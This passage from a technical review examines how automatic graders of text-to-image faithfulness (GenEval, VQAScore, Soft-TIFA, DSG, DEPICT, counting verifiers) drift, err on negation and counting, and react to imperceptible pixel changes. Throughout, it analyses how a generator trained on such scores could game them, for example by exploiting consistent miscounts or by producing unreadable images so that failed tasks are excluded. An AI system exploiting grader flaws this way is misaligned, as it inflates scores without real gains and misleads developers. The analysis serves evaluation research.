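GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human judgments for the two oldest generators. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, its score was 17.7 points below the human score, a gap several times larger than the gains that papers had been reporting. GenEval also ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, though people ranked it first. With expanded prompts, people judged at least 94.8 percent of the images correct for each of the last four generators in the table, so the prompts had become too easy to distinguish between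 them.

Benchmark drift occurs when a fixed grader agrees less with people as image generators change. Kamath and colleagues attribute it to a shift in what generated images look like. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and fails on scenes that are rare there. In one example, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush, but the detector labeled it a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO appear in bathrooms and hands, while things in the sky tend to be birds.

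A grader whose error rates never change could also produce much the same table. Suppose it rejects 20 percent of correct images and accepts 19 percent of wrong ones, whichever generator made them. It would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 44.9 and Gemini a score of 75.8, almost exactly what GenEval gave them. The two kinds of error roughly cancel out for a weak generator, but a strong generator makes few wrong images to accept by mistake, so the wrongful rejections dominate. These error rates fit some of the other generators less well (they would give Qwen-Image 75.4, when GenEval gave 81.4), but a widening gap between two averages is still weak evidence that the detector itself has deteriorated.

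*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that generates an image, checks it against a list of requirements, and edits or regenerates it until the checks pass. GenEval rejected 227 of the system's images. In the paper's audit, the language model GPT-5.5 reviewed these images and judged that 190 (83.7 percent) met the requirements, including all 16 in the category with two objects and 75 of 90 in the category where two objects need different colors. No people took part in the audit, so it shows a disagreement between two automatic graders, of which the newer is probably right. Because it covered only rejected images, it can't show how many incorrect ones GenEval accepted.

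Both audits found a grader that is too strict, whereas gaming comes from a grader that scores wrong images higher than people would. Strictness could still distort training. If a detector recognizes toothbrushes in bathrooms but misses them elsewhere, a generator would be rewarded for drawing them in bathrooms, and its score would rise with no gain in faithfulness.

### GenEval 2 and the validation of Soft-TIFA

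Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to replace the old benchmark, using the 800 prompts and Soft-TIFA scoring described earlier. The prompts draw on 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and the numbers from two to seven, often in odd combinations such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". For half of the prompts, a person used a checklist to mark which atoms each generator's image got right. An image counted as correct only if every atom was right. The researchers decided that one person per image was enough after a trial in which three people agreed completely on 91 percent of 200 cases.

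They measured how well each grader agreed with people by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure applied earlier to the invented grader. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with people deciding which images are correct and ties counting as half. Guessing yields 50 percent and perfect separation 100 percent. With Qwen3-VL as the vision-language model, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5 percent, VQAScore 92.4 percent and TIFA 91.6 percent.

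The order changes with the model that answers the questions.

| Vision-language model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA (geometric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (August 2024) | 89.8 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) | 90.0 | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL (September 2025) | 91.6 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 90.6 |

VQAScore ranked last in agreement with people when used with the two older Qwen models and first with GPT-4o. The ranking also changed with the wording of the generator's prompt, even though the graders always used the original wording. With Qwen3-VL, VQAScore led TIFA by 93.5 to 91.2 on images made from the original prompts. On images made from expanded prompts, VQAScore fell to 90.5, while TIFA stayed above 91. Which scoring method agrees best with people therefore depends on the vision-language model and the set of images.

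Two features of the study favor a high AUROC for Soft-TIFA. The first is that the human checklist and the grader's questions come from the same list of atoms. If an image for "a sheep" shows several sheep, neither the questions nor the checklist covers the extra ones, so the person and the grader agree. The study can therefore measure how well the model answers the questions, but it can't detect errors that the questions don't cover.

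Second, the test mixes easy and hard prompts. On the original prompts, people judged 43 percent of the images correct when the prompt had three atoms and 1 percent when it had ten, averaged over the eight generators. A grader that ignored the image and simply gave shorter prompts higher scores would have an AUROC of 79 percent across all eight generators and 75 percent for Gemini's images alone, calculated from the published success rates. Soft-TIFA's 94 percent is still far better, but a good part of its margin over the 50 percent expected by chance comes from separating easy prompts from hard ones. That doesn't help in training methods such as Flow-GRPO, which compare each image with others made from the same prompt.

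### Why a high AUROC can go with an inflated score

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave it unchanged, so it can't be used to check whether the average score is right. Soft-TIFA's average was consistently too high.

| Generator (original prompts) | Correct prompts according to people | Soft-TIFA (geometric) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
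| Stable Diffusion XL | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Bagel | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 31.0 | 44.6 |

The largest gap is again Gemini's, with a score of 44.6 where people found 31.0 percent of the prompts fully correct. Much of this gap could come from the formula rather than from the false acceptance that gaming needs. For example, a vision-language model might give nine atoms of a ten-atom prompt a probability of 1 and correctly give the tenth only 0.01. People would call the image wrong and count it as 0, but its geometric mean is the tenth root of 0.01, or 0.63. For a three-atom prompt with one such error, it would be 0.22. Averaging in these nonzero scores for wrong images pushes the overall score above the share of correct prompts even when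 the model makes no mistakes. Kamath and colleagues note a milder version of this effect, that soft scores pull high values down a little and low values up.

The human and Soft-TIFA averages are much closer for single atoms. People marked 84.4 percent of the atoms in Gemini's images as correct, and the arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA gave 82.8. But the grader was far too strict on verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", giving Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average of 31.4, compared with 65.0 from people.

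The inflated averages matter most to someone who reads the score as a success rate. If training raises a generator's score from 34 to 45, its developer can't conclude that 11 more prompts in every hundred now produce correct images, because some of the increase could come from images that are still wrong but contain fewer errors.

### Drift in question-answering graders

Benchmark drift continues even when a vision-language model replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues calculated the AUROC of VQAScore separately for each of the eight generators, using each of the three Qwen models. Each model did well on generators released before it and progressively worse on those released after it. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments dropped less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that, on an unfamiliar kind of image, a question about a single atom is easier to answer than one about the whole prompt,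 but they expect that Soft-TIFA could drift in the same way over a longer period.

This is better evidence than the gap between GenEval's average and the human average, because the share of correct images doesn't by itself affect the AUROC. But newer generators make subtler mistakes. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 33.7 percent of the atoms right and Gemini 84.4 percent, so a wrong image from Gemini is usually a near miss. Such images should be harder for any grader to tell from correct ones, whatever the grader's release date. The argument for drift rests on the timing of the decline, which started later for the newer Qwen models. That pattern is suggestive, but it comes from three vision-language models in one family and eight generators, and it could look different in a larger sample.

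Drift happens without anyone optimizing against the grader, so it isn't evidence of gaming. But if ordinary progress in image generators can lower VQAScore's agreement with people, there is little reason to assume that agreement measured before training on the score still holds afterwards. A generator trained on a score is in effect a new generator that came out after the grader, and it may differ from its predecessor in exactly the respects that affect the score.

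### Errors on single questions

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison at the level of single questions. The benchmark has 600 prompts in English and Chinese, each with up to ten test points, which are short descriptions of something the image must show. Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the prompt, the image and the test points, and labels each point as satisfied or not. To check these labels, five people independently judged 1,200 cases from ten generators, without seeing Gemini's labels or knowing which generator had made the image.

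Wang and colleagues found that Gemini agreed with the majority of the five people in 86 percent of cases, while individual people agreed with the majority of the other four in 94.8 percent. Gemini's accuracy was lowest for logical reasoning, at 80 percent, and highest for style, at 90 percent. For text in images, it was 87.5 percent. PaLI had matched people on only 14 percent of questions in that category in 2023, but the two studies used different images and questions.

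The 86 percent agreement makes Gemini look more reliable than it is, because the images satisfied most of the test points. The published scores for the ten generators imply that, by the human majority's judgment, the images met 992 of the 1,200 points and failed 208. Gemini wrongly rejected 95 of the satisfied points (about 10 percent) and wrongly accepted 73 of the failed ones (35 percent). Wang and colleagues conclude from the counts that Gemini is moderately conservative, but the rates suggest that it is lenient.

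| Grader | Agreement with people | Failed points accepted | Satisfied points rejected | Correlation of generator rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 35% | 10% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 33% | 9% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 62% | 16% | 0.90 |

A model can rank generators much as humans do and still misjudge many single images. In the last row, Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted well over half of the failures, yet its ranking of the ten generators had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. A developer could use it to compare generators, but in training it would miss most of the errors in the sample.

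Wang and colleagues also sorted Gemini's 168 disagreements with people by their main cause.

| Main cause | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Share of all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions or logic | 20 | 28 | 28.6% |
| Position, relation or action | 19 | 22 | 24.4% |
| Borderline visual evidence | 16 | 20 | 21.4% |
| Written text | 8 | 14 | 13.1% |
| Subjective or vague criterion | 10 | 11 | 12.5% |

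The first two rows, which cover compositional and relational cases, make up 53 percent of the disagreements. People also disagreed with one another more often in the categories where Gemini did worse, so some of these cases have no clear right answer. A generator's real faithfulness can't change much on a test point where people are evenly split. But the difference between 86 and 94.8 percent agreement means ambiguity explains only part of Gemini's errors.

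A generator can exploit Gemini's errors only if it can trigger them reliably. If Gemini wrongly accepts the same kind of picture every time, such as two people standing close together when the prompt asks for a handshake, training can make that picture more common. Training can't do this when Gemini accepts a failed test point at random, perhaps because of a slip in its reasoning that wouldn't recur. The classification gives the topic of each error but doesn't show whether the error is consistent or random.

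### Faithfulness and overall preference

Some reports of disagreement with people use a different kind of human judgment, votes between two images. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an open image generator, compares six recent generators' ratings from such votes on LMArena with their scores on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a benchmark with long prompts. GPT-Image-2 had the highest rating from people but only a middling position on both benchmarks. The Boogu team saw the same reversal in its own work, where an experimental version of its model scored 0.92 on GenEval and the released version, which the team considered stronger, scored 0.85. The team blames saturated prompts, benchmark questions that leak into training data, and a mismatch between the benchmarks and what users ask for.

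The mismatch is less clear on GenEval than on DPG-Bench. In the longer lists in *Boogu-Image-0.1*, GPT-Image-2 ranks second of 14 on GenEval, with 0.89 to the leader's 0.90, and 13th of 17 on DPG-Bench. The team also has an interest in arguing that scores and votes differ, since its released models do better in votes than on GenEval.

More importantly, LMArena voters choose the image they prefer. Beauty, realism and style all count, so a faithful but dull picture can lose. A generator could therefore rank higher on a faithfulness score than in the votes even if the grader made no errors and the developer didn't game the score. The reversal is good evidence against using these benchmarks to measure overall quality. Testing whether the faithfulness scores are accurate would require a vote on faithfulness alone.

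Mun and colleagues held such a vote on 200 prompts from DrawBench, an older collection of test prompts. Volunteers saw an image from their system next to one from the plain generator and said which matched the prompt better, and separately which looked better. The average VQAScore was 0.856 for the plain generator and 0.896 for the new system. On faithfulness, people chose the new system 54.1 percent of the time, counting ties as half, which was not statistically different from 50 percent. People could therefore reliably see little or no improvement from the 0.04 rise in VQAScore. The system hadn't used VQAScore to choose its images, so gaming probably doesn't explain the mismatch, and a rise this small may just be hard to interpret.

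### Comparing images made from the same prompt

Comparing images that share a prompt is closest to what happens in training and selection. In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) took two images from different generators for each of 2,000 prompts and had experts decide which followed the prompt better, with ties allowed. They then tested three scoring methods: VQAScore, a checklist of separate yes/no questions, and a vision-language model they had trained on expert reviews to deduct points for errors in the whole image.

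| Grader | Agreement on image pairs (0.5 = chance) | Correlation of generator rankings |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Checklist of questions | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Trained whole-image judge | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The agreement on image pairs is also an area under a curve, calculated only for pairs where both the experts and the grader preferred one image. It is much lower than the AUROCs of more than 90 percent on GenEval 2. The studies used different prompts, generators and raters, which may explain some of the drop, but another possible cause is that the difficulty of the prompt no longer helps the graders. The three graders again look better at ranking generators than at comparing images. Liang and colleagues designed the checklist and the whole-image judge, which is a reason for some caution about these two graders' lead over VQAScore, but not about the generally low agreement.

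This task is harder in training, where the images in a group come from a single generator. They tend to share its strengths and weaknesses, so they often differ less than images from two generators do. None of the studies here reports how well a grader orders such images. That result would be more useful to someone who plans to train on the score than another correlation across prompts.

Even an excellent result on ordinary images would leave the top of the scale largely untested. The human study for GenEval 2 covered about 5,600 images from original and expanded prompts. In the invented case, the original generator made a wrong image once in 27,000 attempts, but training with a weak penalty could make that image as common as the correct ones. If real errors were that rare before training, a random sample of 5,600 images would contain none of them about 81 percent of the time, and a single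 one would hardly change the AUROC. Validation on an unoptimized generator can therefore show that a grader is poor, as it did for GenEval, much more easily than it can show that a grader is safe to optimize.

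## Tests with negation, counting and relations

Researchers can write prompts that a grader will misjudge if it only checks for the right objects, rather than wait for a rare error to turn up in a random sample. A generator can exploit a grader that accepts wrong images, while a grader that rejects correct ones trains the generator to avoid what the prompt asked for.

### Word order

CLIPScore did worse than random guessing on Winoground, the test of word order. Four experts assembled its 400 examples by hand (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, *Winoground*, 2022). One example pairs two photographs with the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A grader that checks only for plants and a lightbulb gives all four combinations of caption and photograph the same score.

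The text score is the share of examples in which the grader scores the right caption higher for both photographs. The image score is the share in which it scores the right photograph higher for both captions. Random scoring gets 25 percent on each. The group score is the share of examples in which the grader meets both conditions. The image score is closest to how graders are used in training and selection, where they compare images for one prompt. When a grader fails that comparison, it has scored a picture with the wrong arrangement at least as high as the right one.

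In 2022 most models scored close to chance. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested several scoring methods with one recent vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B. VQAScore had a group score of 75.5 percent, the arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA 64.8 percent and DSG 44.5 percent. With the much smaller InternVL3.5-4B, VQAScore's group score was 31.0 percent, so the model matters at least as much as the method.

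DSG lost points partly because its right-or-wrong marks produce ties. When Ramos and colleagues replaced probabilities with such marks on a fixed set of questions, the group score fell from 64.8 to 48.5 percent. DSG's questions are also a problem. Splitting captions into elementary statements produced identical questions for both captions in 13 percent of the examples, compared with 0.5 percent when the model wrote questions directly from the caption. When the questions are identical, a picture that gets full marks for its own caption also gets them for the reversed one, even with a better vision-language model.

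VQAScore rejected both captions, including the correct one, for 18.5 percent of the photographs. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered cut this to 7.4 percent and raised the group score to 78.2. But reasoning also pushed the probabilities toward 0 or 1, which created ties. In a smaller test, reasoning lowered VQAScore's correlation with human ratings of generated images from 0.71 to 0.66.

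A low Winoground score doesn't always mean that a grader ignores word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5 percent of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5 percent had unusual wording.

### Graders that always expect "yes"

DSG and Soft-TIFA score "yes" as the correct answer to every question. For the prompt "a plate without a banana", the questions might be "Is there a plate?" and "Is there a banana?". The scores below use invented probabilities.

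| | Plate without a banana | Plate with a banana |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a plate?", probability of "yes" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "Is there a banana?", probability of "yes" | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Mean, expecting "yes" both times | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Agreement rule (explained below) | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The vision-language model answered every question correctly, but the grader lowered the faithful image's score and gave the wrong image a nearly perfect one. A generator trained on this score would learn to add the banana.

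Ramos and colleagues drop the assumption by asking each question twice. The model first answers from the image, giving probability v to "yes" and v′ to "no". It then answers from the caption alone, without the image, giving t to "yes" and t′ to "no". The mark for question i is

aᵢ = vᵢ × tᵢ + v′ᵢ × t′ᵢ

which is the probability that the two answers agree. It is high if both are "yes" or both are "no". Each question also has a weight,

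wᵢ = |tᵢ − t′ᵢ|

so a question that the caption doesn't settle counts for little. The decomposed score is the weighted average of the marks, (w₁a₁ + … + w_N a_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N). In the example, if the caption-only answers give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the plate and 0.02 for the banana, the faithful image scores 0.96 and the other 0.52. DEPICT, the complete grader, averages this score equally with VQAScore.

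The negation test uses 5,914 photographs from NegBench, each with one correct caption and three wrong ones. The captions describe what is present, what is absent ("a kitchen with no people"), or both. A grader succeeds if it gives the correct caption the highest score, so random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. All methods in the table below use Qwen3.5-27B. The last three columns show correlations with human ratings of generated images, including those in RichHF, a set in which people rated how badly each image departs from its prompt.

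| Grader | Negation accuracy | Winoground group score | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 34.7% | 44.5% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) | 19.1% | 64.8% | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| VQAScore | 84.7% | 75.5% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Agreement rule alone | 88.3% | 65.8% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| DEPICT | 86.9% | 74.5% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Soft-TIFA did worse than guessing because it marks down correct captions that describe an object as absent and rewards wrong captions that describe a visible object as absent. For example, "no table" leads to the question "Is there a table?", and the answer is yes when the photograph shows one. When the correct caption was purely negative, Soft-TIFA chose it only 2.6 percent of the time. VQAScore avoids the problem because its single question contains the negation.

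The 19.1 percent applies to one setup, in which Ramos and colleagues told the model to phrase every question positively and then applied Soft-TIFA's rule to the results. TIFA's expected answers can be "no", so a method that asks separate questions doesn't have to fail on negation. DSG, which used its own questions, failed partly because its first step found no elementary statements in 47 percent of the negative captions, so it had nothing to ask about.

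Ordinary validation studies can easily miss this flaw because few of their questions have "no" as the correct answer. The model inferred from the captions that "no" was correct for 87 percent of the questions about purely negative captions, but for at most 4 percent of the questions on TIFA160, GenAI-Bench, RichHF and Winoground. The flaw also appears with generated images. On GenAI-Bench prompts that contain a negation, the correlation with human ratings was 0.06 for Soft-TIFA, 0.26 for DSG, 0.53 for VQAScore and 0.60 for DEPICT.

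VQAScore still beat the agreement rule on Winoground, GenAI-Bench and RichHF. Combining the two gave the highest correlation with human ratings on all three, although the lead over the best existing method was statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench. The improvement over VQAScore came from the bottom of the scale, where people rated DEPICT's lowest-scoring images worse than VQAScore's. The two methods' highest-scoring images were about equally good. Optimization favors the highest-scoring images, so the better correlation may offer little protection against gaming, except on prompts with negation.

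The rule can also introduce false acceptances. The same model answers from the image and from the caption, so if it assumes something that neither supports, the two answers agree and the image gets a high score.

### Negated colors, materials and positions

NegBench mostly concerns missing objects. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) covers negated attributes and relations, such as "a non-wooden bench" or a backpack that is "not above" a parking meter. The named objects must still appear, so an image without a bench fails the first prompt. The benchmark has 4,800 prompts, each with one to four statements, of which up to two are negated.

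Image generators often draw what a prompt excludes. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven generators on 211,200 images, using object detectors and other specialized vision models to check each requirement. For prompts with a single color to get right, the success rate was 85.0 percent when the prompt asked for the color and 31.3 percent when it excluded the color. In 41.5 percent of the failed statements across the whole benchmark, the image showed the excluded attribute or relation. A grader that counts "yes" as correct even when the question is about something excluded would therefore reward a mistake that generators already make often, so training could reinforce it from the start.

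In the human study, 36 people judged 600 generated images, with three people per image. They answered one question for each object and each statement. The questions were always in positive form, so for "a non-wooden bench" they said whether the bench was wooden. An image counted as correct only if the majority's answers fit every part of the prompt; 206 images were correct and 394 were wrong.

Eight vision-language models answered the same questions. The best, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted 32 of the wrong images (8 percent) and rejected 37 of the correct ones (18 percent). The benchmark's detector-based grader accepted 46 wrong images and rejected 31 correct ones. This comparison somewhat favors the grader, because the researchers had tuned its detectors' cutoffs on 140 of the 600 images.

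The direction of the models' errors depended on how the question was worded. In a second run, the researchers phrased the questions about negated statements in negative form. The table shows results only for negated statements.

| Vision-language model | Question | Violations accepted | Correct statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | "Is the bench wooden?" | 20% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | "Is the bench non-wooden?" | 42% | 15% |
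| Qwen3-VL-8B | "Is the bench wooden?" | 16% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | "Is the bench non-wooden?" | 64% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | "Is the bench wooden?" | 49% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | "Is the bench non-wooden?" | 4% | 74% |

Rewriting every question so that its expected answer is "yes" is therefore a poor fix for the flaw in DSG and Soft-TIFA. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the resulting grader would accept nearly two thirds of the violations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes the opposite error because it tends to answer "no" to both versions. It changed its answer between versions for only 41 percent of the statements, though the correct answer always changes. A generator trained with that model and the negative wording would lose most of its reward for following a negation.

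Asking about the whole prompt at once worked less well here than it did on Winoground. With Qwen3-VL-32B, a single question matched the human verdict on 73.5 percent of the images, and separate questions matched it on 88.5 percent. The single question was especially unreliable for relations. Its scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.70 for color but only 0.38 to 0.48 for the four kinds of relation. Separate questions raised the correlations for relations to between 0.53 and 0.64. The comparison somewhat favors separate questions, because the human verdicts came from answers to the same questions. Still, the result shows that a strong Winoground score doesn't guarantee good judgments on longer prompts with several relations.

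### Counting errors that cancel out

A count has a clear right answer, so a grader is easy to check image by image. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 6,240 images with Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. Some prompts asked for a number of phones, chairs or traffic lights, and others for a number of parts, such as the leaflets of a clover or the drawers of a dresser. One of the researchers recorded whether each image allowed a clear count and what the count was. An image passed if it was countable and had the requested number.

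They measured agreement with Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ measures agreement corrected for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction is large when most images pass. On the 2,280 test images, the human grader passed 79.3 percent and a grader built on Gemma 4 E4B passed 76.5 percent. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those pass rates would match on 65.5 percent of the images. The two graders' verdicts matched on 75.0 percent, so κ is (0.750 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655), or about 0.28.

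| | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Images passed (human: 79.3%) | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| Agreement with the human verdict | 75.0% | 92.1% |
| κ | 0.277 | 0.764 |
| Wrong images accepted | 53% | 17% |
| Correct images rejected | 18% | 6% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published pass and agreement rates. Both graders' totals are within 3 points of the human total, but the Gemma grader accepts more than half of the wrong images and rejects many correct ones, and these errors offset each other in its total. An object detector in the same study came within 5 points of the human total, although its agreement with humans was practically at chance level (κ = 0.016). Its total was close because it underrated phones and chairs and overrated traffic lights.

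The errors depended heavily on the object. FLUX.2-dev often drew several signal heads on one pole, which the human rules treated as uncountable. With one set of instructions, Qwen3.5-27B still scored FLUX.2-dev's traffic-light images 74 points above the human score. These are false acceptances under the study's rules, but the rules are debatable, and two of the researchers agreed on the verdict for only 86 percent of the traffic-light images. Clovers led to false rejections instead, and three graders scored Qwen-Image's clovers 22 to 40 points below the human score. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, counted the leaflets correctly in only 60 percent of the countable clovers and overestimated by about half a leaflet on average.

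A consistent miscount can cause a question-answering model to reject correct images and accept incorrect ones. If the model always counts one leaflet too many, it will reject a four-leaf clover when the prompt asks for four leaflets and accept a three-leaf one. A generator trained on its answers could learn to draw one leaflet fewer than the prompt requests.

Li and colleagues also tested questions in TIFA's style, asking Qwen3.5-27B whether an image contained exactly 2 objects, exactly 3, and so on. It answered 97.1 percent of the questions correctly, but it accepted the true count and no other for only 90.4 percent of the images. This fell to 63.3 percent for dresser drawers. Accuracy on yes/no questions looks better partly because most of the proposed numbers are wrong and easy to rule out.

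The grader's errors also affected comparisons between generators. People scored Qwen-Image 25.4 points above FLUX.2-dev, and all 20 combinations of grader model and instructions shrank that gap, by 7.5 to 25 points. People scored a third generator, Z-Image, 4.7 points above FLUX.2-dev, but four versions of a Qwen3.5-4B grader ranked FLUX.2-dev higher. Z-Image's scores were accurate, so the reversal came from wrongly accepting FLUX.2-dev's images. FLUX.2-dev gained without being trained on these graders, because they often miss the kinds of mistakes it usually makes.

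### When correct images are rare

False acceptances distort a score more when the generator rarely succeeds. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure and had a person check the images from five generators, Flux and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The four newer generators succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time on prompts that require colors to go with the right objects, but all five had a success rate of zero on prompts that asked for a specific number of objects or a long text.

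Suppose a grader accepts 90 percent of correct images and 10 percent of wrong ones. If 95 percent of the images are correct, fewer than 1 in 100 accepted images is wrong. If only 5 percent are correct, about two thirds of the accepted images are wrong, though ideal pass/fail training would still raise the share of correct images to about 32 percent. If none are correct, every accepted image is wrong, and training has no correct images to reinforce.

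Hayes and colleagues designed their benchmark to test graders as well as generators. They criticize VQAScore for generally giving high scores, which makes it hard to spot the tasks that generators usually fail. In their own grader, a language model writes a question suited to the type of failure, such as "How many dogs are in this image?", and a vision-language model answers it. The language model then compares the answer with the prompt. The question doesn't reveal the requested number, so the vision-language model can't just agree with it. Hayes and colleagues report that the grader's results correlate highly with human judgments for counting and written text.

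The newest image generators still fail on most prompts that are hard enough. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts with strict requirements, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The best text-to-image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9 percent of the scored tasks, and GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which drew by writing code, reached 40.5 percent.

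*GenOlympiad* checks in steps whether the dice in a picture add up to 131. The grader first asks easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and gives zero if any answer is wrong. A vision-language model then draws a box around each die, checks the boxes, and tries again if they are wrong. A fixed program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers that the model read from the dice. On 117 questions that needed this kind of evidence, the step-by-step method matched the human majority 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.4 percent when a vision-language model answered directly.

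If the model can't mark the objects reliably within a set number of attempts, the grader leaves the task out of the score. This avoids a guess but could create a new way to game the score, since a generator can raise its average by making an unreadable picture whenever it would have failed. Generators with lower scores had more tasks left out (rank correlation −0.92). They had no incentive to make unreadable pictures on purpose, but leaving these tasks out may have raised their scores.

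Hu, Bell and Zheng also replaced the grader's vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1. Each pair of models gave the same result on at least 96.7 percent of 365 questions. With Gemini, the default, the grader disagreed with people on 4.7 percent of them. If the other two had similar error rates and made their mistakes independently, each pair would have agreed on only about 91 percent. The higher agreement suggests they share many errors, perhaps because the scoring program stayed the same. A generator that learned to exploit one model's errors might therefore get undeserved high scores from the others too, so a second vision-language model from another company may be a weaker check on training than one would expect.

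## Tests that alter an image without improving its match to the prompt

Researchers can use hard prompts to find which wrong images a grader accepts. They can also change something in a finished image that has nothing to do with the prompt, then score it again. If the image still shows the same things, any change in the score is the grader's error, so nobody has to rate the image.

### Brightening an image by one step

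A digital image stores the color of each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) added 1 to every number below 255 in images that Stable Diffusion 3 had made from 1,000 COCO captions. They inspected a few of the altered copies by eye and couldn't tell them from the originals. The table shows how far the scores moved on a 100-point scale. Its last column, from the same study, gives the gap between the best and worst of four generators.

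| Grader | Average change | Largest change | Best to worst generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 | 14.92 |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 | 0.63 |
| DSG | 3.09 | 50.00 | 10.43 |

VQAScore was the most stable metric, but it still gave two seemingly identical images for "A sculpture of a green hot rod on a city sidewalk" scores of 43.85 and 33.49. Altering an average image changed its CLIPScore by more than the gap between the best and worst generators' scores.

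The changes in the table are absolute differences, so a drop counts the same as a rise. The study doesn't show that brightening raises scores, and the rises and drops may largely cancel over 1,000 images. Someone could still inflate a model's score by scoring the original and brightened copies of each image and keeping the higher-scoring one. The higher of two scores exceeds their average by half the difference between them, which is about 1.5 points for DSG. In the same study, the DSG scores of Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Sigma never differed by more than 0.84 points.

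Zhang and Wan chose their change without examining the graders. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) instead used software to calculate changes that would mislead CLIP, raising the scores of bad images and lowering those of good ones. Although no pixel value changed by more than 2, CLIP then scored random noise above the output of a strong image-editing model.

### Why one answer can move a score by 50 points

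DSG averages right-or-wrong marks, so with N independent questions, one changed answer moves the score by 100/N points. The prompt "a wooden bench" yields two questions, whether there is a bench and whether it is wooden. If the answer about the wood changes from yes to no, the score falls from 100 to 50. A longer prompt can produce the same drop when one question depends on another. "A brown dog and a red ball" yields four questions, but a "no" to "Is there a dog?" also loses the mark for the dog's color, so the score again falls from 100 to 50.

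Right-or-wrong marks also magnify small changes in the vision-language model's probabilities. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the mark falls from 1 to 0, while a score that used the probability itself would fall by only 0.02. This probably helps explain why VQAScore was steadier than DSG.

Sometimes the probability itself swings widely. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered "yes", then "no" after they shifted the picture two pixels to the left. The probability changed by far more than is needed to flip a borderline answer.

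One test used 27 altered copies of each image, made by shifting, cropping, padding, rescaling or tilting it, or by adding text. Across five open models, between 4 and 9 percent of the copies produced a different answer from the original. Because each image had so many copies, the answer changed at least once for 23 to 52 percent of the images, depending on the model. Larger commercial models did no better on the mildest changes. Sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 7 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

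Counting was among the least stable skills. In a separate test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sideways shifts changed the answer at least once for 31 percent of counting questions, compared with 14 percent of questions about the scene as a whole. The images that produced unstable answers were only weakly correlated across models (0.11 to 0.35). A second grading model should therefore catch many of the scores that rise by accident, and catch them more easily than mistakes that both models make consistently.

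### Changing the random seed

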